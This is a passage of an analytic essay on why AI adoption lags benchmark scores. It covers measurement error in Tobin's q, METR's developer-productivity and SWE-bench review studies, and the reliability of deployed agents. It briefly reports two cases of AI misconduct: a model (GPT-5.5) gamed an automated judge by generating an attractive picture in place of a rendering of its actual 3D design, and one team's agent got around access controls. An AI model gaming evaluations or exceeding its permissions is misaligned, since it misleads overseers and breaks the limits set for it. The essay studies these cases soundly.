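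Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Such comparisons leave out businesses that closed, so they may make the recovery look better than it was. The study also doesn't have the year each plant adopted AI, so it can't show when the losses ended.

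McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement". Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. Older plants lost the most, and abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets, could explain about half of their loss. These changes are signs of real disruption that an unrecorded asset alone would not produce. The losses also do not seem to arise simply because weaker plants adopted AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

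But the disruption may be partly due to unreliable AI. McElheran and colleagues suggest that a plant unsure of its new system might keep a second production line running as a backup. The cost of that line would appear in the data as an adjustment cost, though the plant would not need the line if the AI were dependable. They also describe an algorithm that learns by trying out new machine settings, so the plant has to accept some spoiled output at first for performance to improve.

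### Tobin's q, where economists did find the error

In another dispute, economists had more success in telling error from slow adjustment. A standard theory says that a firm should expand when an extra unit of capital would be worth more to it than the unit costs. Researchers usually approximate this value by Tobin's *q*, the ratio of the stock market's valuation of a firm's capital to the cost of replacing it. Expansion also has adjustment costs, and under the usual assumptions about them the theory predicts a straight line,

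$$\frac{I}{K} = a + \beta q + u,$$

where $I/K$ is investment relative to the firm's capital, and $u$ stands for other influences. The more expensive it is to adjust, the smaller $\beta$ should be. When economists estimated $\beta$, it was tiny. Many inferred that adjustment costs were implausibly high and that firms would take implausibly long to respond to good prospects.

Erickson and Whited (2000), in *Measurement Error and the Relationship between Investment and q*, pursued another possibility, that researchers were using a poor measure of $q$. The theory concerns what a manager expects to earn from new capital. The data contain share prices, which are subject to fads, and estimates from company accounts, which omit assets such as staff skills. Random error of this kind flattens the line. Some firms have a high measured $q$ only because of the error, and their managers have no reason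 to invest more. In the simplest case, the slope that researchers find is

$$\beta_{\text{found}} = \beta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error. If half the variation in measured $q$ is error, the slope halves. A slope of 0.02 could thus mean that firms respond weakly to an accurate $q$, or that they respond twice as strongly to a $q$ that researchers measure badly.

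To distinguish these, Erickson and Whited used the fact that true $q$ is skewed, with a few firms far above the rest. After removing the averages and the effects of well-measured variables, let $\eta$ be what remains of true $q$, $x=\eta+\varepsilon$ of measured $q$, and $y=\beta\eta+u$ of investment. The variances of $x$ and $y$ and their covariance provide three equations for four unknowns, so they cannot settle the matter. But if $\eta$, $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are independent of one another, then

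$$E[y^2x]=\beta^2E[\eta^3], \qquad E[yx^2]=\beta E[\eta^3].$$

Dividing the first average by the second gives $\beta$, however noisy the measure is. If $\beta$ is 0.04 and $E[\eta^3]$ is 100, the two averages are 0.16 and 4, and their ratio is 0.04. Without skewness, both averages would be zero and the method would fail.

Erickson and Whited applied an extended version to 737 US manufacturing firms between 1992 and 1995. The slope rose from 0.014 to between 0.033 and 0.045, and the share of the variation in investment that $q$ explained roughly doubled. Only a little over 40% of the variation in measured $q$ reflected true $q$. These figures are from the original article, to which Erickson and Whited (2010) published a correction.

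They separated the error in $q$ from the firms' response to $q$. They declined to calculate adjustment costs even from the corrected slope, because many different cost functions would produce the same line. Their result removes the main evidence that firms were implausibly slow, but it does not show how slow the firms were.

The method depends mainly on the independence assumption, which is stronger than a lack of correlation. The equations would no longer hold even if $q$ were only harder to measure for firms with good prospects. Erickson and Whited tested for violations and found only one borderline sign of them in eight tests. But when they simulated violations large enough to matter, the tests detected them only 23 to 53% of the time. In *Treating Measurement Error in Tobin's q* (2012), they compared this method with two others and found that any of them could give biased results if its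 assumptions were wrong.

The J-curve suggests one way they could be wrong. Unrecorded assets raise a firm's share price and so create error in $q$. Peters and Taylor found that $q$ explained investment considerably better when such assets were counted. If firms build unrecorded assets when they buy recorded ones, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume, the error rises and falls with investment.

### Could the same method work for AI?

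In the AI analogy, true reliability corresponds to true $q$, the benchmark score to measured $q$, and adoption to investment. If adoption responds only weakly to better scores, firms may be slow to adopt, or the scores may be a noisy measure of how well the system would do their work. With data on enough firms and systems, one could try to estimate the noise in the same way.

Erickson and Whited's method would miss a constant error. It allows measured $q$ to be too high by a constant amount, because a constant doesn't change the slope. If every benchmark overstated reliability by the same 15 points, the method would find no noise, but the scores would still mislead every buyer.

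A more serious difficulty is that AI's true reliability can change with use. Suppose two surgeries like the one with the rebooking emails buy the same model, which has a benchmark score of 95. One owner likes new technology and starts using it at once. Within a year her staff have made the preparations that raise its success rate from 80 to 97 emails in 100. The other owner waits, and his system would still get 80. A researcher who surveyed both surgeries then would find that the more reliable system was the one in use, and might conclude that reliability had led to adoption, when the owner's enthusiasm had led to both.

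Her enthusiasm is part of $u$, the other influences on adoption. It has raised true reliability, so $\eta$ and $u$ are no longer independent. It has also changed the error in the score from 15 points too high to 2 points too low, so $\varepsilon$ depends on $u$ as well. A larger survey would not help, because its data would have the same dependence.

Erickson and Whited faced a milder version of this problem, because investment today can affect what further capital is worth. They dealt with it partly by assuming that new capital takes a year to become productive, so that this year's investment cannot affect this year's profits. The equivalent for AI would be to measure reliability on a firm's own tasks before it adopts the system, and then to record its decision before anyone has had time to improve the data or learn how the system behaves. The independence assumption might be reasonable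 over a few weeks, provided the test itself did not prompt the firm to start preparing, but it would not be reasonable over the years that factories took to move their machines and retrain their staff.

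## Coding agents: how adoption disturbed the measurement

The newest experiment on how much AI speeds up technical work, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), has no group working without AI. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model extra training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

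METR abandoned an earlier experiment because programmers disliked working without AI and kept some tasks out of the study. The new design avoids both problems, but because nobody works unaided, it can only show how much more one model helps than another. A single task with a measurable goal also closely resembles a benchmark question, so the newer model's advantage may be smaller than 1.8 for a researcher with vaguer goals.

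### Two experiments with programmers

The first experiment ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, Fortune reported. The result applies to tools that developers have long since replaced.

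The second study began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and METR again randomised each task. The table gives the results from *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026). A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| | First experiment | Second, returning developers | Second, new developers |
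|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Some people announced this as an 18% productivity gain, but Bowley (2026) corrected that reading in *METR's developer productivity research*. Both new intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal of AI's effect on productivity. The main reason was that more developers were refusing to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The pay cut probably made both problems worse.

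METR also had trouble measuring how long tasks took. If an agent runs for an hour while the developer spends ten minutes directing it and 50 minutes on something else, she could reasonably record either ten minutes or 60. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

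Even clean data would not have shown how much of the usefulness gap came from overstated benchmarks and how much from slow adoption. Between the two experiments the models improved, and the returning developers had time to get better at using them. The change from +19% to −18% would have combined these effects, and it would have described only the ten developers who were still willing to do half their work without AI.

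### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each. All ten take 100 hours by hand and 69 with AI, a saving of 31%. If she withholds from the study the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the remaining seven take 70 hours by hand and 63 with AI, and the experimenters report a saving of 10%.

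Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the AI and no-AI groups comparable only among the tasks that developers submit. The 10% figure is therefore correct for those seven tasks but not for her work as a whole.

More generally, let all tasks take equally long by hand, and let $s$ be the share on which AI helps most. AI saves a fraction $h$ of the time on these and $l$ on the rest. If developers withhold a share $w$ of the most improved tasks, the experiment finds a saving of

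$$\frac{(1-s)\,l + s(1-w)\,h}{1-sw}.$$

In the example, $s$ is 0.3, $h$ is 0.8 and $l$ is 0.1. If four in ten such programmers withhold their three best tasks and the others withhold nothing, $w$ is 0.4 and the estimate is 24%, a much smaller error than an estimate of 10%. METR similarly argues that the bias in its own data has a limit, because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. A developer who refuses to take part has the same effect as one who withholds every task.

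Now suppose a new model does the three tasks in one hour instead of two. The true saving rises from 31% to 34%. But if all the programmers withhold those tasks because of the improvement, the experiment's estimate falls from 24% to 10%, even though the AI has become more useful and more people rely on it.

The argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up. There is reason to doubt this, because in the first experiment they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. But someone who is too optimistic about every task may still rank the tasks correctly. TFD (2026) checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI made tasks about 6% faster across the whole sample, and 12% faster among those that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially. Their predictions therefore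 contained some information, and withholding such tasks would lower the estimate. The size of that effect is uncertain because the tasks developers never submitted may differ from the ones they did.

METR attributes most of the refusals to developers' higher expectations of AI, which may have risen because the models improved, people got used to them, or both. One developer compared doing too much by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Such a habit can make unaided work feel intolerable even when AI saves little time, so the refusals are much better evidence that developers have adopted AI than that it makes them faster. METR still concluded from its conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it regarded the experiment itself as only very weak evidence of how much more.

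### When AI changes what people work on

Adoption can also distort measurement in the other direction. Some developers in the second experiment said they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited their agents. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) gave the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. If AI halves the time each code change takes and she still divides her day evenly between the two, she produces four documents and eight code changes.

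Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50%. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it has risen by 41%. METR shows that the gain in value always lies between the other two gains if people choose their tasks sensibly and judge AI's effects correctly.

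The range of estimates widens as AI improves more at some tasks than at others. If a code change that used to take a developer five hours now takes one, she is 67% faster on the work she did before and 200% faster on the work she does now, while the value of her day rises by 124%. All three figures are correct, and she might give any of them if asked how much faster she has become. The 200% figure includes tasks she would never have done when they took five hours. METR's trials measured something between the speedup on the old work and the speedup on the new work, because developers chose their tasks without knowing whether they could use AI.

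This may be one reason surveys give such high figures. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, half of them regular users of the coding agent Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had guessed in the first experiment, though they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work in two cases and judged both claims exaggerated.

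Records of finished work can be used without asking people about their productivity, but interpreting them requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day into the main version of its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation, which some of his colleagues disagree with, assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be.

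METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Programmers cannot bias this measure by withholding tasks, but it relies on benchmark scores, so any error in the scores affects it.

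### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR measured the error in SWE-bench Verified scores by comparing automated test results with human reviews of the same code. SWE-bench Verified, once a leading coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to the software, and an automated grader runs tests to check whether the change fixes the problem. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, go into a project. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told whether a change came from a person or an AI.

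The share of changes that the maintainers would have merged was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR (2025) had already suspected this from a smaller exercise in which its own staff reviewed the changes.

This difference is almost entirely measurement error. Both standards are applied to the same code, so reluctance to use AI can't affect the difference. Anyone who took a score of 60% to mean that the model would resolve 60% of a project's problems to the maintainers' satisfaction was misled.

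The maintainers objected to some changes because they didn't properly fix the problem, and to others because they broke something else. In other cases the code worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These objections about quality mattered more as the models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose. Many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them, and so counted as successes on the benchmark, but maintainers still wouldn't merge them because of their quality.

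The gap was about the same when METR counted a change as successful if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so reviewers were not simply rejecting good work over minor flaws.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with one another, and standards may change, so some rejections of AI-written code have little to do with the code. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate becomes 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap would be 34.9 points, and more than ten of those points would be error from relying on one reviewer's verdict, on top of the benchmark's own error.

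The adjustment assumes that the maintainers reject good AI-written code as often as good human code. Even with the adjustment, the comparison is unequal, because the human changes had already passed a real review, in which developers usually revise their work after comments, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore warns against using the figures to compare AI with people.

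The gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Gans's model would predict this, since a score's error depends on whose work the system is doing. But each project had only one or two maintainers as reviewers, so the pytest reviewer may just have been strict.

These numbers describe models up to late 2025. In February 2026, shortly before METR published the review, OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress among the best models. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) gives OpenAI's reasons as faults in the tests and contamination, which happens when a model has seen the benchmark's problems or answers in training. METR found some signs that the gap was widening as models improved, but these largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best of their time.

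The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives better evidence that newer models can widen such a gap. The centre tests models on commissioned work such as floor plans and 3D models, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. To save money, it built an automated judge and adjusted it until its acceptance rate for older models' work matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models that were not used in the adjustment, the automated judge accepted far more work than people did. GPT-5.5, one of the newer models in the test, had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of its 3D design instead of producing the picture from the design itself.

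### How much of the 24 points could users remove?

METR thought that better instructions, and more work on getting the best out of the agents, could probably fix many of the remaining problems with quality and conventions, so it did not conclude that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. Someone who attributes the usefulness gap to slow adoption could go further and argue that the 24 points reflect an unprepared user. A project could write down its conventions, add tests for the agent to run before submitting code, and let the agent revise its code after comments. These are complementary investments, much like those that raised the dental surgery's success rate from 80 to 97 emails in 100.

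The objection is convincing for code that works but ignores a convention nobody had told the agent about, but less so for code that doesn't fix the problem. Extra tests might catch some of these failures, but someone has to know what to test, and the changes had already passed the benchmark's tests.

It also matters whether users do the extra work once or for every change. Writing a guide to a project's style might take a day and improve every later change, so maintainers who never write one are arguably slow to adopt. If a person has to read each change closely and send half of them back, that work continues for as long as the agent makes mistakes, so it is misleading to call it an "investment", which suggests it will end.

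In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms through records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, and compared firms that adopted coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some of this is what one would expect from code that passes tests but falls short of maintainers' standards, but some would happen even if the code were perfect, because there is more of it to read and the firms have no more reviewers than before. Better review tools would help in both cases, so a firm that fixed its bottleneck by buying them still wouldn't learn whether the problem had been the quality of the code or the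 amount of it.

METR could test the 24-point gap more cleanly by giving the same models the same 95 problems again, this time with a style guide, a style checker and a round of comments, and asking maintainers for another blind review. If the gap fell to 14 points, users could have removed the other ten points by preparing better.

It would still be unclear whether to attribute the ten points to the model or to slow adoption. A newer model might write to the project's standards without a guide, and METR found that most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Suppose a guide alone gains ten points, a newer model alone gains the same ten, and the two together still gain only ten. The guide and the newer model are then substitutes, with an interaction of minus ten, whereas for the freight forwarder, reliability and reorganisation were worth more together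 than separately. Either the guide or the newer model can be credited with all ten points, and once one of them has closed that part of the gap, the other adds nothing.

A US export-control order created an unplanned test of whether better models lead to more finished work. The order shut off Fable 5 from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, and programmers who had relied on it had to use older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard studied their output, and Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) summarises the findings. The rate at which developers got their work merged barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 didn't reliably raise it either. Starting to use a coding agent at all made far more difference than which model it ran on.

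The shutdown changed the model while the developers, their habits and their software stayed much the same. Few situations come closer to separating the causes, and this one suggests that the better model's extra ability added little to merged work. That seems to conflict with METR's November pilot, in which Fable 5 nearly doubled people's speed, but the pilot compared it with the older Opus 4.6. Both results could also hold if review is the bottleneck, because a team whose reviewers are already fully occupied won't merge more code when its agents write faster. A count of merged changes would also miss any improvement in their size or quality, and two and a half weeks is short enough that work begun with Fable 5 may have kept the count up. The estimate of the larger effect from adopting an agent has the same weakness as METR's second experiment. Developers choose when to start, and may well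 start when they have a lot of code to write.

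## How companies deploy AI agents they do not fully trust

A programmer can run tests on an agent's code before anyone depends on it. Few other kinds of work can be checked so quickly, and companies that use agents for work without such a check usually restrict what the agents may do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results concern 86 agents already in use or in a pilot.

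Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the plan. Another agent diagnoses faults in online services and writes reports for the engineers, but it can't make changes to the live system.

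Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent moved code to a new version of a data-processing system in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes did no damage. Its changes had to pass automated checks before they went live. Restrictions were tightest for agents that dealt with outside customers, where mistakes did more harm. A firm that followed the forwarder's delegation threshold would do the same.

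These teams were willing to use AI and to pay for it. Seventeen of the 20 used proprietary models, and they considered the running costs negligible next to the salaries of the experts the agents helped. The wider survey also included prototypes and research systems, which ran for more steps without human involvement than the deployed agents did. Developers evidently knew how to build agents with more freedom but chose to restrict the ones real users would depend on. They had reasons besides reliability, since step limits also reduce costs and waiting times.

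### Small numbers and missing companies

Every survey question was optional, so the percentages come from far fewer than 306 people. The 68%, for example, comes from 60 answers. Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents rely mainly on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check the output. That figure comes from 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, so it shows only that 23 teams used human checks, many of them alongside automated ones.

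Of the 29 people who ranked their challenges, eleven (38%) put core technical performance first, five (17%) chose compliance and one (3%) chose governance. The other twelve chose either data quality or a category that covers old systems, testing and security. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the true figure for core technical performance could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. That category also includes speed and computing costs, not just reliability. The ranking therefore doesn't show that unreliable agents are a bigger obstacle than slow organisations.

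The researchers found their first interviewees through professional contacts and the rest through referrals and events for agent developers. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley conference, in an online course, at a meetup and on social media. Most respondents who gave a role were engineers, who see technical problems firsthand but may not hear about legal objections until someone else has dealt with them.

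People who are already building agents can't tell us why other companies have none. Suppose 100 companies want an agent. Security rules stop 40 of them, another 30 try one and find it too unreliable, and the remaining 30 deploy one. A survey of the companies that deployed one would give the same results if security rules had stopped 10 companies and unreliability had stopped 60. Surveys of customers have a similar limitation. Fortune (2025) reported a CB Insights finding that nearly half of the customers using AI agents had concerns about reliability, but these customers were also already using agents.

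### Four aspects of reliability

Whether a restriction makes sense depends partly on how predictable the agent's failures are. Suppose two agents each get 60% of customs declarations right. The first succeeds on the same 60 in every 100, while the second has a 60% chance on each. If the freight forwarder can tell which 60 the first agent gets right, it can delegate those and save £6,000 per 100 declarations. It would lose an average of £20 on each declaration it gave the second agent, whichever ones it chose. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would give both agents the same score.

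*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure the reliability of AI agents. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

To measure *consistency*, they run each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of the runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

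$$(2p-1)^2.$$

This score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. With only five runs, it can overstate how consistent an erratic agent is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly and occasionally all have the same result. The full consistency measure also includes whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

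*Robustness* is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. To alter the conditions, the researchers make tools fail at random, rename data fields, change date formats and reword the instructions.

*Predictability* is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers check whether its ratings match its success rate (calibration) and whether its successes get higher ratings than its failures (discrimination). An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

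*Safety* covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are. A language model judges both and could be wrong. The overall reliability score averages only the other three measures.

A high outcome consistency score doesn't mean an agent is reliable, because an agent that failed every task on every attempt would score perfectly. A company needs to know both how often an agent fails and whether the failures are predictable.

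### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, and on τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the final results use only the other 26, on which accuracy was higher. On GAIA, agents could sometimes find the answers in a file or on a website, so Rabanser and colleagues blocked access to those sources.

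The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months. Reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*. But the consistency formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task where the five runs didn't all agree. The final version corrects this and adds newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but still finds only small improvements in reliability over 24 months. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents has 16.7% accuracy and 0.69 reliability, while the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85.

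The table compares two OpenAI models on the airline tasks, with figures from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Reliability improved almost as much as accuracy, relative to the room each had to improve. Accuracy rose by 19 points, which cut the share of tasks the model got wrong by 48%. Reliability rose by only 0.08, but it started closer to perfect, and that gain closed about 40% of the remaining distance. Some of the improvement may come from different reasoning settings, since the researchers tested GPT-5.2 at more than one. On GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor.

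Newer models still vary a lot from one attempt to the next. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of a set of software tasks written by experts. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only nine. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and on all five attempts for 15. Opus 5.5 earned full credit on slightly more attempts overall, so a company that can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer it, but one that needs the first attempt to be right would do better with Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model on individual tasks, but the variations cancelled out, so its total score barely changed between runs and would have made it look very steady to a buyer who saw only that score.

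*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that had hazards added to the agent's surroundings. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Retrying wouldn't have recovered most of the loss, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt but only 44% of the hazardous ones even when its best of four attempts counted. Rabanser and colleagues had found most models highly robust to technical faults and format changes, though they warned that their tests covered only some of the disruptions agents meet in practice. Measured robustness evidently depends on which disruptions the tester chooses. If a company's ordinary working conditions resemble the hazardous version, it has good reason to keep its agent in a controlled setting, even if the agent scores well on clean tasks.

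### When is a restriction too cautious?

A company that limits its agent to ten supervised steps will look like a slow adopter in usage data. It buys little computation and delegates small tasks, much like the employees OpenAI's chief economist described. But it may be responding correctly to a failure rate that benchmarks do not show.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that companies should require more reliability from agents that work more independently. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can still be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output, which helps explain why coding assistants spread before they were dependable. The same agent might be unacceptable if nobody checked its work. Unreliability can therefore affect how a company uses AI without stopping it from using AI.

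The forwarder's limit on steps between checks has a general form. If each stretch must be right with probability at least $r$, and the agent gets each step right with probability $s$ independently of the others, the limit is

$$n = \frac{\ln r}{\ln s}$$

steps, rounded down. With $r$ at 90% and $s$ at 99%, that is ten steps. If $s$ is 99.9%, it is 105 steps, so a limit of ten would be far too cautious. But if the company with the better agent needs 99% of stretches to be right, because its mistakes are expensive, the correct limit is ten again. Someone who sees only the limit can't tell a timid company from a careful one.

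We could call the limit excessive only if we knew how often the agent succeeds on longer runs of the company's own work, and what failures and checks cost. For the freight forwarder, an error costs £200 if undetected and £50 if the clerk catches it, so each catch saves £150. If a check costs £25, checking every declaration is worthwhile only if more than one in six is wrong. If the agent gets 67% right, the clerk should check them all. At 90%, checks cost £25 per declaration but save an average of only £15. A forwarder that knew this and still checked everything would be too cautious, and would lose £10 per declaration.

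The clerk's records would help show the error rate, but they could mislead. If the clerk approves 99% of declarations, the agent may be excellent or the clerk may have stopped reading them. The company could find out by slipping in declarations with known mistakes, or by having a second person check a sample.

A company could also let the agent work without interruption on old cases, or alongside staff, without using its output. But rare failures take a long time to rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 successes in a row. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. At 50 cases a month, the first test would take six months and the second five years. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that in high-stakes work, how an autonomous agent fails matters until its success rate reaches 99.9% to 99.999%.

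If the agent was good enough all along, the months the company spent testing it count as diffusion lag. The testing was still reasonable, because the company didn't know the agent was good enough. A benchmark it could trust for its own work would have shortened the wait, so unreliable scores can delay adoption even when the agent is reliable.

Many companies probably don't know whether they are being too cautious. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark of their own, and only 39% of those who answered the survey question had compared their agent with the software or people it might replace. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling test cases can take months. The developers of the insurance agent learn about some mistakes only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval comes late.

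We might also watch what companies do when a better model comes out. If they restricted the old agent because it was unreliable, we would expect them to relax the limit after testing the new one. But one software team found that its instructions and scaffold depended on how a particular model behaved and could break with a newer one. The team kept the old model running alongside the new one, which an outside observer might mistake for indifference to better AI.

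### Old systems and security rules

Some restrictions have little to do with how well the agent works. In five of the 20 case studies, old computer systems and existing security or compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has blamed similar obstacles for slow sales to large companies.

Pan and colleagues also report that correctness problems grew with task complexity in two of these five cases, a human-resources agent and a software-development agent. A third team, which built an assistant for cloud engineers, had no adequate test set. The other two, a communications service and the agent that diagnoses faults, appear only in the list of teams that old systems and rules held back. They are the best candidates for useful agents that had to wait, but their absence from the other lists doesn't prove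 they were reliable.

Some companies also forbade certain outside software libraries, so their teams had to write their own. A better model wouldn't have changed that policy. Similarly, if the customs authority's old system accepted declarations only from a person at a keyboard, the forwarder's delay would be diffusion lag, however accurate its agent was. Surveys of deployed agents will miss the worst cases, in which a company never got permission to start.

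Security rules can also be a response to unreliability. Six teams let their agents read data but not change it, which Pan and colleagues describe as protection against both mistakes and security risks. One team found that its agent could get around access controls when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. A security officer who withholds approval for that reason is reacting to how the agent behaves, so organisational slowness doesn't account for all the months an agent spends in security review.

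A company could learn more about why an agent remains read-only by recording when the team that built it judged it good enough and when the security department approved it. If the team was satisfied in March and approval came in September, a more accurate agent might not have shortened the six-month delay. If approval came first and the team still refused to let the agent change anything, the obstacle was the team's doubts about the agent. If neither the team nor the security department is satisfied, improving only the agent or relaxing only the rules will leave the agent read-only, and usage data will show no change.

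## Holding the model fixed: practised users, better software and ChatGPT's reasoning models

If a company kept the same agent and changed only its rules, its staff or its software, any improvement would have to come from that change. AI developers have data that approximate this experiment, because millions of people with different habits use the same few models.

### Do practised users get better results?

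In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its chatbot, Claude, at least six months earlier with people who had signed up more recently. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026 and used Claude to judge whether each had succeeded. It then made several estimates of how much more often the longer-standing users succeeded, controlling for different factors in each.

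| What Anthropic held equal | Extra success of longer-standing users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 percentage points |
| The task | about 3 points |
| The task, the model, the kind of use and the country | about 4 points |

The 5-point figure comes from the simplest possible regression,

$$S_i = a + bT_i + e_i,$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ succeeded, $T_i$ is 1 if the user signed up at least six months ago, and $e_i$ is everything else. Here $b$ is just the difference between the two groups' success rates. To hold the task equal, Anthropic gave each type of task its own constant in place of the single $a$, so that $b$ compares people only with others who asked for the same kind of thing, such as a corporate valuation.

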